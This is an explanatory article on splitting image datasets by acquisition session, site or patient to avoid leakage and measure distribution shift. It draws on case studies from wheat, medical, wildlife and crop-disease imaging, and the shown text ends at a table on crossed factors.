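# Splitting Image Test Sets by Acquisition Session to Measure Distribution Shift

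## Test sets, distribution shift and what an acquisition session is

Splitting an image test set by acquisition session means assigning all the pictures that one camera took in one place over one short period, as a batch, to either the training data or the test data. Developers of image-recognition models do this because pictures come in batches, such as a year of scans from one hospital's machine, or four hundred photographs that an agronomist takes of one wheat field on a June morning, all in the same light. A model trained on half of the wheat photographs will probably do well on the other half, but its developers learn little from that about how it will do in another field next month.

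### Training, validation and test sets

Models of this kind learn from images that people have already labelled, for example with the species of an animal or a box around each ear of wheat. An algorithm fits the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, to one part of these images, called the training set. Developers then use another part, the validation set, to compare versions of the model and to choose settings that the fitting doesn't determine, such as how long to train or how confident a detection must be to count. Each choice tailors the model slightly to the validation images, so after enough rounds the validation score overestimates how well the model performs on new images. Developers therefore need a third part, the test set, which they should not use until they have made their last choice.

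European law uses the same division. *Article 3* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data as data used to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings, and testing data as data used to evaluate the system independently. *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems that learn from data to have all three. The definition of testing data does not settle whether the test images may come from the same hospital, machine and week as the training images.

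In practice, validation images can also be used for training. *Global Wheat Head Detection Challenges* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' report on the Global Wheat Challenge, a public competition held in 2020 and 2021 to find wheat heads (the grain-bearing spikes) in field photographs. Entrants received labelled training images and unlabelled validation images. They could submit predictions for a validation score up to 50 times, and a private test set determined the final ranking. Every winning team also trained on the validation images, using its model's predictions as labels. In 2020 the organisers had drawn the validation and test images at random from the same groups of photographs, so the winners had in effect trained on unlabelled pictures from the groups used for the final ranking. For 2021 the organisers drew the two sets from different groups.

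A random split assigns each image to training or test independently of the others. The justification is the assumption that training and test data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), one of the most common assumptions in machine learning according to a 2021 Stanford AI Lab post about a distribution shift benchmark. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its label and $P(x,y)$ the distribution from which the pairs come. If every test pair is drawn independently from $P$ and was not used to fit or choose the model, then, on average over such draws, the model's accuracy on the test set equals its accuracy on $P$.

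This assumption can fail in two ways. Next year's images may come from a distribution other than $P$, so that they are not identically distributed, and images that come in batches are not independent. For the first wheat dataset, David, Madec and colleagues (2020), in *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) dataset*, cut 4,698 square images out of 2,219 photographs, taking up to six from a single photograph. A random split would put many squares from the same photograph in different sets, and because those squares share the camera, the light and the plot, information about the test images would leak into training.

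The same researchers object to their discipline's custom of training on one part of a field trial and testing on the rest, because no theory guarantees that the network will still perform well on new acquisitions. No theory guarantees this for a network that has passed a test on another continent either, but the distant test is better because it gives evidence about performance on new acquisitions. The researchers' own first split put 3,422 images from Europe and North America into training and kept 1,276 from Australia, Japan and China for testing.

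### Forms of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions that produce a model's training data and the data it receives later. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ can be factored as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and in the common forms of shift, one factor changes while the other stays the same.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, includes small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, and the model has to decide whether each patch contains tumour. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and earlier work suggests that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in such data. Staining changes how a patch looks but not whether it contains tumour. Koh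 and colleagues balanced the two classes, so differences in how common tumours are cannot explain differences in score.

In **label shift**, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change but $P(x \mid y)$ does not. For example, ecologists leave camera traps, which are triggered by heat or motion, at fixed spots in the wild. The mix of species differs from spot to spot, but a fox looks much the same at each. A model trained where foxes are common will tend to predict "fox" for a blurred animal, which lowers its accuracy where foxes are rare.

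In **concept shift**, the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, changes. David, Madec and colleagues warn that institutions may follow different labelling protocols. Under theirs, annotators drew a box around a wheat head at the edge of an image only if more than 30% of its base was visible. An institution with a different threshold could label the same pixels differently. More training images labelled under the 30% rule would not help, because the model would only learn that rule better.

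Real shifts seldom involve only one factor. Koh and colleagues report that camera traps differ in light, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequencies of the animals. A fall in the test score is therefore compatible with any of these forms of shift, and usually with several at once.

### Domains as a mixture

For the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues sidestep the question of which factor moved. They take the data as a mixture of $D$ domains, each a group of data with its own fixed distribution $P_d$, and let training and test differ only in how much weight each domain gets:

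$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weights on each side are non-negative and sum to one. In the 2020 wheat data, one location at Tsukuba in Japan supplied 994 of the 1,276 images outside the training set, so an average over those images gives Tsukuba a weight of about 0.78. A random split gives both sides the same weights, apart from sampling variation. The distributions $P_d$ may differ in any way, including stain, species mix or labelling rule.

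The training domains $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$ are those with $q_d^{\text{train}} > 0$, and the test domains $\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}$ are those with $q_d^{\text{test}} > 0$. (The printed paper has the test weight in both definitions, evidently by mistake.) In what Koh and colleagues call domain generalization, none of the test domains occur in training ($\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} = \emptyset$). In what they call subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training ($\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$), and only the weights change.

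These tests differ a great deal in what one can infer from old measurements. Let $a_d$ be a model's accuracy on fresh images from domain $d$. Its accuracy on any test mixture is then $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} a_d$, where $q_d^{\text{test}}$ is the share of test images from domain $d$. Suppose a model gets 90% right at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, and 90% of the training images come from A. Its accuracy on a random split will be about 87%. If B later supplies half the patients, accuracy falls to 75%, which one can calculate without new images as long as each hospital's own distribution stays the same. No mixture of the two hospitals can bring accuracy below 60%. This is why, for seen domains, Koh and colleagues typically look at the worst domain.

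Suppose a hospital C contributed nothing to training. The model's accuracy there, $a_C$, has not been measured, and the accuracies at A and B give no lower bound on it. Estimating $a_C$ requires either collecting labelled images at C or holding out A or B entirely as a stand-in. The stand-in is informative only if C resembles the other hospitals to some degree. Koh and colleagues choose training and test domains that are similar to each other because the problem is otherwise intractable. For unseen domains, they typically report the average error.

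Some problems fall between the two settings. A domain with a handful of training images formally counts as seen, though a model may have learned almost nothing from it. The satellite images in WILDS deliberately combine both settings. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, so the test years are unseen, but the same world regions appear in both sets.

### The definition of an acquisition session

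The letter $d$ can stand for anything that groups images. In WILDS it is the hospital for tissue slides, the camera for wildlife photos, the experimental batch for microscope images of cells, and the acquisition session for wheat images. The wheat researchers had to define a session, and they revised their definition within a year.

In their 2020 paper, David and colleagues describe their 11 groups of images, or sub-datasets, as generally corresponding to acquisition sessions, meaning series of images of the same experiment taken on the same date with the same camera. According to their tables, however, four of the 11 groups spanned several dates, and one of those four also mixed two cameras.

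*Global Wheat Head Detection 2021* (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021) redefined a sub-dataset as "a consistent set of images acquired over the same experimental unit" and "during the same acquisition session with the same vector and sensor". The vector is whatever carries the camera (a hand, cart, tractor or gantry), and the experimental unit is roughly one field trial. As a definition of a session, this is circular because it uses the term itself, so later papers had to define it. Koh and colleagues specify a location, time and sensor. David, Ogidi and colleagues (2023) specify a single site, a single date, specific illumination and one image acquisition system. The common core is a set of images from one place, in one period, with one sensor and platform. "Period" is safer than "date" because the 2021 inventory gives only a month for five of its 47 sessions and no date for another.

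A site is the place or institution, and it usually has several sessions. Gréoux, in the south of France, has five sessions in the 2021 inventory, from 2018, 2019 and 2020. In *The Global Wheat Full Semantic Organ Segmentation (GWFSS) dataset*, which describes the consortium's later dataset, Wang, Zenkl and colleagues (2025) report that the French institute Arvalis contributed 200 subsets from 18 sites in two years. They also report that researchers at Eschikon in Switzerland monitor about 350 wheat varieties at least once a week.

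A condition, such as growth stage, is a property of the recording that can recur at any site and in any session. In the 2021 inventory, 14 sessions on five continents are labelled "filling", the stage when the grain fills out. So if developers hold out the 2020 session at Gréoux, the model may still have trained on other sessions from Gréoux, and if they hold out all of Gréoux, it will still have trained on wheat at the filling stage. The WILDS version of the wheat data also separates training and test sessions by continent, with 18 training sessions from Europe and 21 test sessions from North America and Australia. The test locations are therefore new to the model, as are some sensors and varieties, but the European sessions already cover every growth stage.

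### Hard cases in the wheat data

The 2021 revision is a useful trial of the definition, because the researchers had to apply it to images they had already grouped in another way. This is what happened to the five groups from 2020 where the question arose:

| Group in 2020 | Sessions in 2021 | What separates them | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| uq_1 (Gatton, Australia) | 6 | six dates, 12 August to 14 October 2015 | 142 |
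| arvalis_1 (Gréoux, France) | 3 | two dates in June 2018 and one in July | 1,055 |
| arvalis_3 (northern France) | 2 | two places, 20 days apart | 608 |
| utokyo_1 (Tsukuba, Japan) | 2 | two sensors, same place and day | 994 |
| utokyo_2 (Hokkaido, Japan) | 1 | left whole | 120 |

David and colleagues revised the sub-datasets so that each would cover a single growth stage, because they wanted to study how stage affects a model. In 2020, each sub-dataset held all the images from one location and one sensor, whatever the stage of the crop. But early in the season the leaf sheath still hides part of the head, and towards ripeness the heads bend and overlap, which makes the labelling more erratic. They report that 11 sub-datasets became 19, but their list of splits and their inventory both give 20: four sub-datasets became 13 and the other seven stayed as they were. Stage may matter less than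 they expected. Koh and colleagues compared four Kansas sessions that differ mainly in stage, and concluded that it does not seem to be the main driver of the drop in performance on new continents.

Two of those Kansas sessions may not be separate under the definition. Both were acquired from a tractor at the same place on 25 May 2017, but the crop was filling in one and ripening in the other. They may come from adjacent trials, which would make them different experimental units, but the inventory doesn't record the experimental unit. Otherwise, somebody split one session by growth stage. The 2020 paper allowed a session to contain more than one stage, and recommended recording the stage of each image in that case.

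Carts with two different sensors photographed the same location at Tsukuba on 22 May 2018, which the definition counts as two sessions. That is the right count for measuring how a model copes with a new camera, but it is dangerous for measuring how the model copes with a new field. A session-disjoint split could put one cart's images in training and the other's in the test set, so both would contain the same location on the same day. Both of the splits that David and colleagues recommend avoid this by keeping the two sessions together in validation.

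The Hokkaido group meets no part of the definition of a session. Its 120 images come from many farms between 2016 and 2019, at different growth stages, and the researchers kept them as one group because it had always been a mixed collection. According to the 2020 tables, they are crops from only 30 photographs taken on six dates, so a strict division would have produced groups of about five photographs each. The mixture notation still allows such a domain, since $P_d$ can be as varied as one likes, but a score on it averages over many circumstances and does not measure performance in a single session.

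The records for a few groups have too little detail to apply the definition. The inventory lists two sessions from Villiers-le-Bâcle, near Paris, with 24 and 20 images and the same month, platform and growth stage, and does not show why they are separate. For other groups, the two editions have conflicting records of the same images. The 2020 tables list one date for the Gatton group, in 2016, but the 2021 inventory lists six dates in 2015. For the Tsukuba group, the 2020 tables list three dates and one camera, but the 2021 inventory lists one date and two sensors. A researcher who formed sessions from the 2020 records would therefore have divided Tsukuba by day and treated Gatton as one session.

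## Why a random split of images overstates performance

A random split ignores sessions, however carefully researchers define them, and many researchers still split their data this way. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of models that classify waste from photographs. Twenty split their data image by image, nine did not describe their split, and only one added a test set recorded on a different day. None of the 30 kept all the photographs of one object together.

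The result is leakage, as with the wheat squares cut from one photograph. The training data give the model information about the test images that it will not have when people use it. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024), a review of the literature on leakage, cites a survey that found leakage in more than 290 papers from 17 scientific fields. The survey lists duplicates, features that stand in for the correct answer, and test samples that depend on training samples as separate errors, but in image collections they tend to occur together because one session can produce all of them.

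### Near-copies and session cues

Images from the same session can raise a model's test score in two ways. First, a test image may be almost identical to a training image, so the model only has to match the two and repeat the label. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of models for British wildlife, a single animal typically triggers a camera trap to take a burst of near-identical frames seconds apart. A model trained on one of these frames will probably label the rest correctly, even if it would fail on the same species elsewhere.

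The model can also learn to recognise a session by its light, background, stain or file compression, and predict whichever class was common in it. Suppose an agronomist photographs mildewed leaves on a cloudy day and healthy ones on a sunny day. Brightness then predicts mildew, even if no two of her photographs look alike in detail. This happens only when the mix of classes differs between sessions. If she had photographed both kinds of leaf in the same proportions on both days, the day's light would not help predict mildew. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the collected data but not under new conditions.

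Deleting near-copies leaves session cues in place. The wildlife researchers found no near-copies of training images in their finished split, but 16–18% of the images they checked had the same camera framing as some training image, with a different animal at a different time. How much the shared framing helps a model depends on how well the view predicts the species.

### How many test images have a session-mate in training

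Let a session have $m$ images, and let a random split send each image to the test set with probability $t$, independently of the others. Consider an image that has landed in the test set. Each of its $m-1$ session-mates is also there with probability $t$, so all of them are there with probability $t^{m-1}$. The chance that at least one session-mate is in the training set is therefore

$$1 - t^{m-1}.$$

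If a random fifth of the images go into the test set, the chance that a test image has at least one image from its own session in the training set is 80% for a session of two images, 96% for three and 99.2% for four. For a session of dozens of images, it is practically 100%.

The leak rate is the share of test images that have a counterpart from the same group in the training set. Averaging the formula over all images gives its expected value,

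$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} m_s\left(1 - t^{\,m_s-1}\right),$$

where session $s$ has $m_s$ images and $N$ is the total number of images. Developers can calculate this from a list of images and sessions before they train anything.

Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, checked the formula on four public collections of cervical cell pictures. Each picture was cropped from a larger microscope image, so cells from the same image share its stain, focus and illumination. With an 80:20 random split, the leak rate was 99.97% for CRIC (11,534 cells from 400 slides) and 92.6% for SIPaKMeD (4,049 cells from 966 microscope fields). SIPaKMeD has about four cells per field, which would give a rate of 99% if every field had the same number of cells. The rate is lower because some fields supplied only one cell, so the training set could not contain another cell from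 the same field. For the same reason, the rate was zero for a collection with one cell per image.

A leak rate depends on how the images are grouped. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting discarded data-centre hardware, has a leak rate of 0.75 under a random split when near-duplicate images are grouped together. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that 28.8% of the test images in the official split of a popular collection of brain scans had a near-identical training image. They also matched scans to the original release to recover patient identifiers, and 95.5% of the test images they could trace came from a patient who also appeared in training. A low rate of copies is therefore only weak evidence that a split does not leak. According to *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), fewer than 2% of the test images in ImageNet, a large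 collection of labelled photographs, overlap with its training images, but a count of overlapping images would miss two different photographs from the same afternoon.

### The random-split score as a mixture

Let $S_{\text{seen}}$ be a model's accuracy on test images whose sessions also occur in training, and $S_{\text{new}}$ its accuracy on images from new sessions. The accuracy on a random split is then

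$$S_{\text{random}} = \lambda\, S_{\text{seen}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{new}},$$

and it exceeds the accuracy on new sessions by $\lambda\,(S_{\text{seen}} - S_{\text{new}})$. Suppose a model gets 95% right in seen sessions and 75% in new ones. With three images per session and a fifth of the images in the test set, the random split gives 94.2%, which is 19 points too high for anyone who plans to use the model in a new field. (The formula is exact for accuracy, which is an average over images. For measures that are not such averages it is only a guide.)

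Since $\lambda$ is close to one as soon as sessions have more than a few images, the random-split score is in practice the score on seen sessions. Almost all the variation in the overstatement must then come from the difference between $S_{\text{seen}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$. For example, Ghosh and colleagues trained up to twelve neural networks on each of two collections of cervical cell images, with random splits and with splits that kept whole fields or slides together. The leak rates under random splitting were nearly the same, at 92.6% and 99.97%. But mean accuracy on SIPaKMeD was 97.14% with random splits and 96.18% with grouped ones, a gap of about one point, while on CRIC it was 90.48% and 78.40%, a gap of about twelve points.

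The formula also shows why deleting leaked images from a test set is not enough. Vangala and colleagues removed all 460 test scans that had a near-identical training image and rescored their nine types of network without retraining them. Balanced accuracy, the average over classes of the share of images that the model gets right, changed by only 0.009 on average. But most of the remaining test scans probably still had the same patient's other scans in training, so the comparison is mainly between two kinds of seen images, and $S_{\text{new}}$ remains unknown. Ghosh and colleagues similarly say that to find out whether leakage changes a score, one has to retrain the model under each way of splitting.

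Even with retraining, a model trained on a grouped split may do worse because its training data is less varied, rather than because leakage has been removed. A random split spreads the training images over more sessions than a grouped split of the same size (18% more microscope fields in SIPaKMeD).

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on SIPaKMeD, using 1,100 cells in every training set and one fixed test set for each comparison. They varied whether the training set included other cells from the test fields and, separately, whether it drew on 504 or 720 fields. Including cells from the test fields raised accuracy by 1.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.51), and the additional fields raised it by 0.00. The gap on SIPaKMeD is therefore due to leakage. The researchers did not run the experiment on CRIC, so the much larger gap there could still have other causes.

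The researchers also looked for the cause of the gain from random splitting. Pixels shared between crops of neighbouring cells don't seem to explain it, since the gain was about the same for test cells that shared no pixels with any training cell (1.68 points) as for those that did (1.78). A more likely cause is that the networks recognise the field a cell came from. Every field in SIPaKMeD contains only one class of cell, and a network trained to tell 424 fields apart placed 25.7% of new cells in the right field, against 0.24% by chance. When the researchers gave each test cell the colour statistics of an unseen field of the same class, the gain fell from 1.72 to 0.46 points, so the colouring of a field seems to matter. The rest of the gain is unexplained, and erasing most of the field information that a simple classifier could extract from the networks' features left the gap between random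 and grouped splits unchanged.

### A timestamp that matches a published model

Session cues are easiest to demonstrate with a classifier that receives no image. Kang (2026) did this in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, using the Crop Disease Diagnosis dataset, which LG AI Research released for a competition in South Korea. The dataset pairs each of its 5,767 photographs of six greenhouse crops with a series of greenhouse sensor readings. The classifier chooses among 25 combinations of crop, disease and severity.

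In 2024, Lee, Park and colleagues published a model for this dataset that combines each photograph with greenhouse climate readings. Adding the readings raised its macro-F1 from 0.8779 to 0.9037. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, and the F1 score of a class combines the share of its images that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right. The gain may not mean that greenhouse climate helps to diagnose disease.

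Kang found that the dataset has only 780 distinct series of readings, and that 96.4% of the photographs share their series with another photograph. Of these shared series, 98.6% come from a single date and 98.4% are associated with a single disease. The dataset does not name the greenhouses, so Kang treats the photographs that share a series as a session. The readings therefore identify a photograph's session and nearly always its disease.

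The published split puts the same name tags in the training and test sets. For 91.9% of its test images, a training image has identical readings. According to the identifiers in the team's released split files, 31.5% of the test images are also in the training set. The published score therefore benefits from exact copies as well as from whatever the model learned about sessions.

On this split Kang trained random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, on different inputs:

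| Input | Macro-F1 on the published split |
| --- | --- |
| None (always the most frequent class) | 0.0135 |
| Sensor readings | 0.8450 |
| Day and time of the photograph | 0.9095 |
| Day and time, with sensor readings | 0.8851 |
| Photograph only (published network) | 0.8779 |
| Photograph and sensor readings (published network) | 0.9037 |

The date and time alone predict as well as the published fusion model. Kang's main criterion was whether the time and the readings together would reach 0.9037, and they did not. The score for the time alone was an additional comparison, and the published figure lies just inside its 95% confidence interval (0.9035 to 0.9156). The result does not prove that the fusion network relied on session identity, but it shows that a model can score 0.90 on this split without any information about a plant. The score is therefore no evidence that the readings carry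 such information.

Kang then drew new splits of the whole dataset, some at random and some that kept all photographs with the same readings together. The classifier that used only sensor readings scored 0.885 on the random splits and 0.653 on the grouped ones, and the classifier that used only the time scored 0.899 and 0.595. Much of the performance on random splits therefore came from series that also appeared in the training data.

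They still score around 0.6, far above the 0.015 from guessing the most frequent class, perhaps partly because the grouped split doesn't separate images by date. The 780 series come from only 64 dates, about 12 per date, so holding out one series leaves others from the same day in training. Kang could not hold out whole dates because four of the 25 classes were photographed on only one date and would have been missing from either the training or the test set. The score of 0.653 may therefore still overestimate performance on new days.

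The same check gave a similar result on a second, much larger Korean dataset of subtropical fruit crops, which pairs each image with soil and air measurements. Kang compared soil chemistry with the time of measurement as predictors of disease in seven crops. Mean accuracy was 0.643 using soil, 0.677 using time, and 0.359 when always predicting the most frequent class. Soil did not beat time by more than 0.02 in any crop. Soil readings beat the most frequent class by 0.251 when pooled over sessions, but by only 0.045 within a single farm on a single day. That remaining advantage could be a real effect of the soil, or it could arise because each reading applies to all images taken until the next one, so the reading indicates the part of the day.

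### Hospitals, scanners and file properties

Several years earlier, medical researchers found similar cues at the scale of whole hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost without error. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the others, so networks could use the hospital system to help predict pneumonia.

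During the COVID-19 pandemic the problem became extreme, because many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected people from another, so any difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) concluded that such systems relied on confounding factors rather than on signs of disease. They looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. The paper adds that even a test on external data is not sufficient, since a shortcut may work there too.

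Shortcuts of this kind can also exist in an image's file properties. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used set of normal and pneumonia chest X-rays from children, officially split into 5,216 training, 16 validation and 624 test images. The researchers trained a classifier only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. They first used five-fold cross-validation on the training images, which predicts each fifth of the data with a classifier trained on the rest, and balanced accuracy was 0.992. When they trained the classifier on the training images and evaluated it on the official test set, balanced accuracy was 0.496, about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

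So the normal and pneumonia X-rays in the training set were stored or processed differently, and in the test set that difference is missing or does not follow the diagnosis in the same way. Near-copies seem to play little part. Only 26 of the released training images were exact duplicates, and no test image had a near-identical counterpart in training at the researchers' main threshold. But the test images differ measurably from the training images. A classifier that guessed which set an X-ray came from reached an AUROC of 0.697, and 0.898 for normal X-rays alone. (AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The released records are too sparse to identify the cause.

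Some research teams pool the official sets and split them again at random, which recreates the conditions of the cross-validation. Vangala and colleagues cite published accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988 from pooled data, while their own network with the highest AUROC had an accuracy of 0.858 on the official test set. These studies also differ in their models and training, so the split may not explain the whole difference. No network in Vangala and colleagues' study received a file size, because the images are decoded and resized first. The pixels plausibly retain traces of the same processing, but this is a guess.

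An official test set can also overstate performance if its images come from the same sources as the training images. The popular brain-scan dataset combines three older collections with different mixtures of tumour and healthy scans, and its official split puts images from the same sources in both the training and test sets. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset's file properties, and it distinguished tumour from no tumour on the official test set with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, about as well as some networks they trained on the scans themselves.

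### Why some gaps are small

In other datasets, random splitting makes little difference. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, used 10,661 images of white blood cells from 73 people to train and test two standard classifiers that label cells as leukaemic or normal. A neural network with fixed parameters extracted the features for both classifiers. Random splitting raised the AUROC of both by 0.039 compared with splits that kept each person's cells together.

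Kashyap and Wasu (2026), in *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, found an even smaller gap. They had 2,048 pairs of satellite image patches from 128 scenes, and a model had to decide whether more than 2% of the pixels had changed between two dates. They trained on random splits and on splits by scene, 30 times each. The mean AUROC was 0.913 for random splits and 0.903 for splits by scene. The paired difference had a standard deviation of 0.022, and the random split did better in 20 of the 30 runs. All 30 runs reuse the same patches, so they are not independent, and Kashyap and Wasu rightly avoid a significance test. The true gap may be 0.01 to 0.02, or zero.

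The table lists the comparisons side by side. The measures differ, so only the rough sizes of the gaps are comparable.

| Data | Group kept whole | Images per group (mean) | Random split | Grouped split | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop disease, sensor readings only (Kang) | sensor series | 7 | 0.885 | 0.653 | macro-F1 |
| Cervical cells, CRIC (Ghosh and colleagues) | slide | 29 | 0.905 | 0.784 | accuracy |
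| Blood cells (Albzour) | person | 146 | 0.920 | 0.880 | AUROC |
| Satellite patches (Kashyap and Wasu) | scene | 16 | 0.913 | 0.903 | AUROC |
| Cervical cells, SIPaKMeD (Ghosh and colleagues) | microscope field | 4 | 0.971 | 0.962 | accuracy |

Group size explains very little of the gap. The blood cells have the largest groups but a modest gap, and with 16 patches per scene, almost every satellite patch in a random test set comes from the same scene as a training patch.

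A more important factor is how well the group predicts the label. In the crop data it predicts the label almost perfectly. The satellite scenes probably predict it much less well, because a scene can contain both changed and unchanged patches. In the five runs for which Kashyap and Wasu give counts, changed patches made up 32–37% of the test set whichever scenes they held out. That share would probably vary much more if each scene were entirely changed or entirely unchanged. Their inputs may also help. The classifier mostly received differences between the two dates, which may cancel out some of what the patches of a scene have in common, such as the type of ground.

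How well the field or slide predicts the class does not fully explain the gap. It is one point in SIPaKMeD, where the field determines the class completely, but twelve points in CRIC, where a slide contains several classes. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the CRIC networks were predicting the most common class of a slide they had seen. They found that having seen the slide made the networks less likely to predict that class for the slide's rarer cells.

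The gap may be smaller on SIPaKMeD partly because the task leaves less room for improvement. Networks that get 96% of SIPaKMeD right on new fields can gain at most four points from training on images from the same fields, whereas on CRIC they could gain 22. The two collections are closer when compared by errors, since random splitting hides a quarter of them on SIPaKMeD and a little over half on CRIC. On SIPaKMeD, the model makes about a third more errors on new fields than the random split suggests, though the gap might look trivial from the accuracies alone.

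The number of independent groups probably matters too. Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, trained networks to detect early Parkinson's disease in thousands of brain scan slices from only 40 people. Accuracy was close to 100% when slices from one person could fall on both sides of the split, and between 60% and 81% when they could not. With so few people, a network can easily learn what each of them looks like but has difficulty learning what the patients have in common. The size of this gap is very uncertain, because each test set had only four people and Rahman chose one of the splits because it gave the best result.

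It is less clear how much the type of model matters. Albzour expects a larger gap for networks that adjust all their parameters to the training images, since they can memorise each person's appearance, but did not test this. Like Albzour, the satellite study used fixed features, so both of the small AUROC gaps could be underestimates for the networks that people normally train. However, Ghosh and colleagues did adjust all the parameters, and the gap varied far more between datasets than between architectures. It was between 0.66 and 1.44 points for all twelve networks on SIPaKMeD, and between 11.6 and 12.8 points for all six tried on CRIC.

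A model may do poorly elsewhere even if its scores on random and grouped splits are close. Albzour also tested the two blood-cell classifiers on 1,867 images from 28 other people, which the organisers of the original challenge had released separately. AUROC fell from 0.88 on the grouped splits to 0.744 for one classifier and 0.781 for the other, a much larger drop than the 0.04 difference between random and grouped splits. With 28 people these figures are imprecise, but leakage between cells of the same person seems to have been the smaller part of the problem.

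## Which unit to hold out: session, subject, camera, site or date

The people in the grouped test sets and in the separately released blood-cell images were equally new to the classifiers, but the classifiers scored much lower on the separate release, so something else had probably changed too. Developers therefore have to choose which kind of group to keep whole. The principle is to hold out whatever will be new when people use the model, and to let training and test data share whatever will stay the same.

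The score is too high if the test images share something with the training images that will be new in deployment. Holding out something the model will have seen by deployment makes the score too low, and developers may then reject a model that would have worked.

A hospital that trains a model on its own X-rays for its own use should hold out whole patients, preferably those from the most recent months, because next year's patients will be new but the scanners and radiographers mostly won't be. A company that sells the same model to other hospitals has to hold out whole hospitals. A split by patient could not have revealed the drop in performance that Zech and colleagues found at outside hospitals. Holding out a whole hospital also withholds its image compression and mix of patients, so the company doesn't have to guess which of these matters. A company with data from only one hospital has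 to collect images elsewhere to create such a test.

Developers can hold out a unit only if somebody recorded it. In *Optimizing Image Capture for Computer Vision-Powered Taxonomic Identification and Trait Recognition*, East, Campolongo and colleagues (2025) advise museums on photographing specimens. They give the example of a mosquito classifier with photographs of the same specimen in both training and test data, and recommend storing a unique specimen identifier with every image. For species kept in bulk, they recommend at least a batch identifier.

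### Cameras that stay in place

Koh and colleagues hold out whole camera traps in WILDS to measure how models perform at new locations. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead used the same cameras for training and validation. Their 630,544 images came from 60 cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique, and each camera took two photographs whenever something triggered it. They kept the two photographs from each trigger event together and randomly assigned 80% of the events to training and 20% to validation.

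Their justification is that long-term monitoring projects tend to leave cameras in place. The 60 cameras also cover most of the landscapes in the monitored area, and the backgrounds change with the seasons. By the matching principle, this is a good argument for sharing locations but not days, because the project will use its model on later months. A camera can fire again after 30 seconds, so a troop of baboons that lingers in front of it produces many events, and a random split puts some of those events in training and others in validation.

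Miao and colleagues also ran their model on 623,333 later images from the same sites, which allows a rough check. Two experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's high-confidence predictions and found 88.6% correct, compared with 90.2% for high-confidence predictions on the validation images. The drop looks negligible, since a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about two points.

But the two figures were measured against different labelling standards. Students and citizen scientists labelled the validation images, and when the experts re-examined confident predictions that contradicted those labels, most of the predictions were correct. If that holds for all such cases, the true validation accuracy was above 95%, and the drop was more than six points.

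The researchers also expected new species in deployment, and they wanted the model to flag them for a human to label. They set aside 14 rare or vague categories, tuned the flagging on 80% of those images and tested it on the rest, of which the model flagged 90.1%. It flagged only 75.7% of the images from 15 further categories that were not used in training or tuning. Those 15 may be harder to flag, but the flagging had already been tuned on the first 14 as examples of "unknown", so 75.7% is the better guide to how the model would handle a species new to the park.

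### Nested and crossed factors

One factor is nested in another if each of its values occurs with only one value of the other. Sessions are nested in sites, because each session takes place at one site, and patients are mostly nested in hospitals. Two factors are crossed if their values combine freely. Scanner models are crossed with hospitals if many hospitals use each model and each hospital uses several.

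When factors are nested, holding out the outer unit also holds out everything inside it, but holding out an inner unit does not hold out the outer one. For example, holding out one of the several sessions at Gréoux still leaves the site in the training set. When factors are crossed, holding out one leaves the other shared between training and test. A test on a new hospital that uses a familiar scanner model does not measure how well the classifier works with an unfamiliar one.

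Holding out both crossed factors costs a lot of data. Suppose every hospital uses every scanner model equally, and developers hold out a fifth of the hospitals and a fifth of the models. The images then divide as follows:

| | Familiar scanner model | New scanner model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar hospital | 64% (training) | 16% |
| New hospital | 16% | 4% (new in both respects) |

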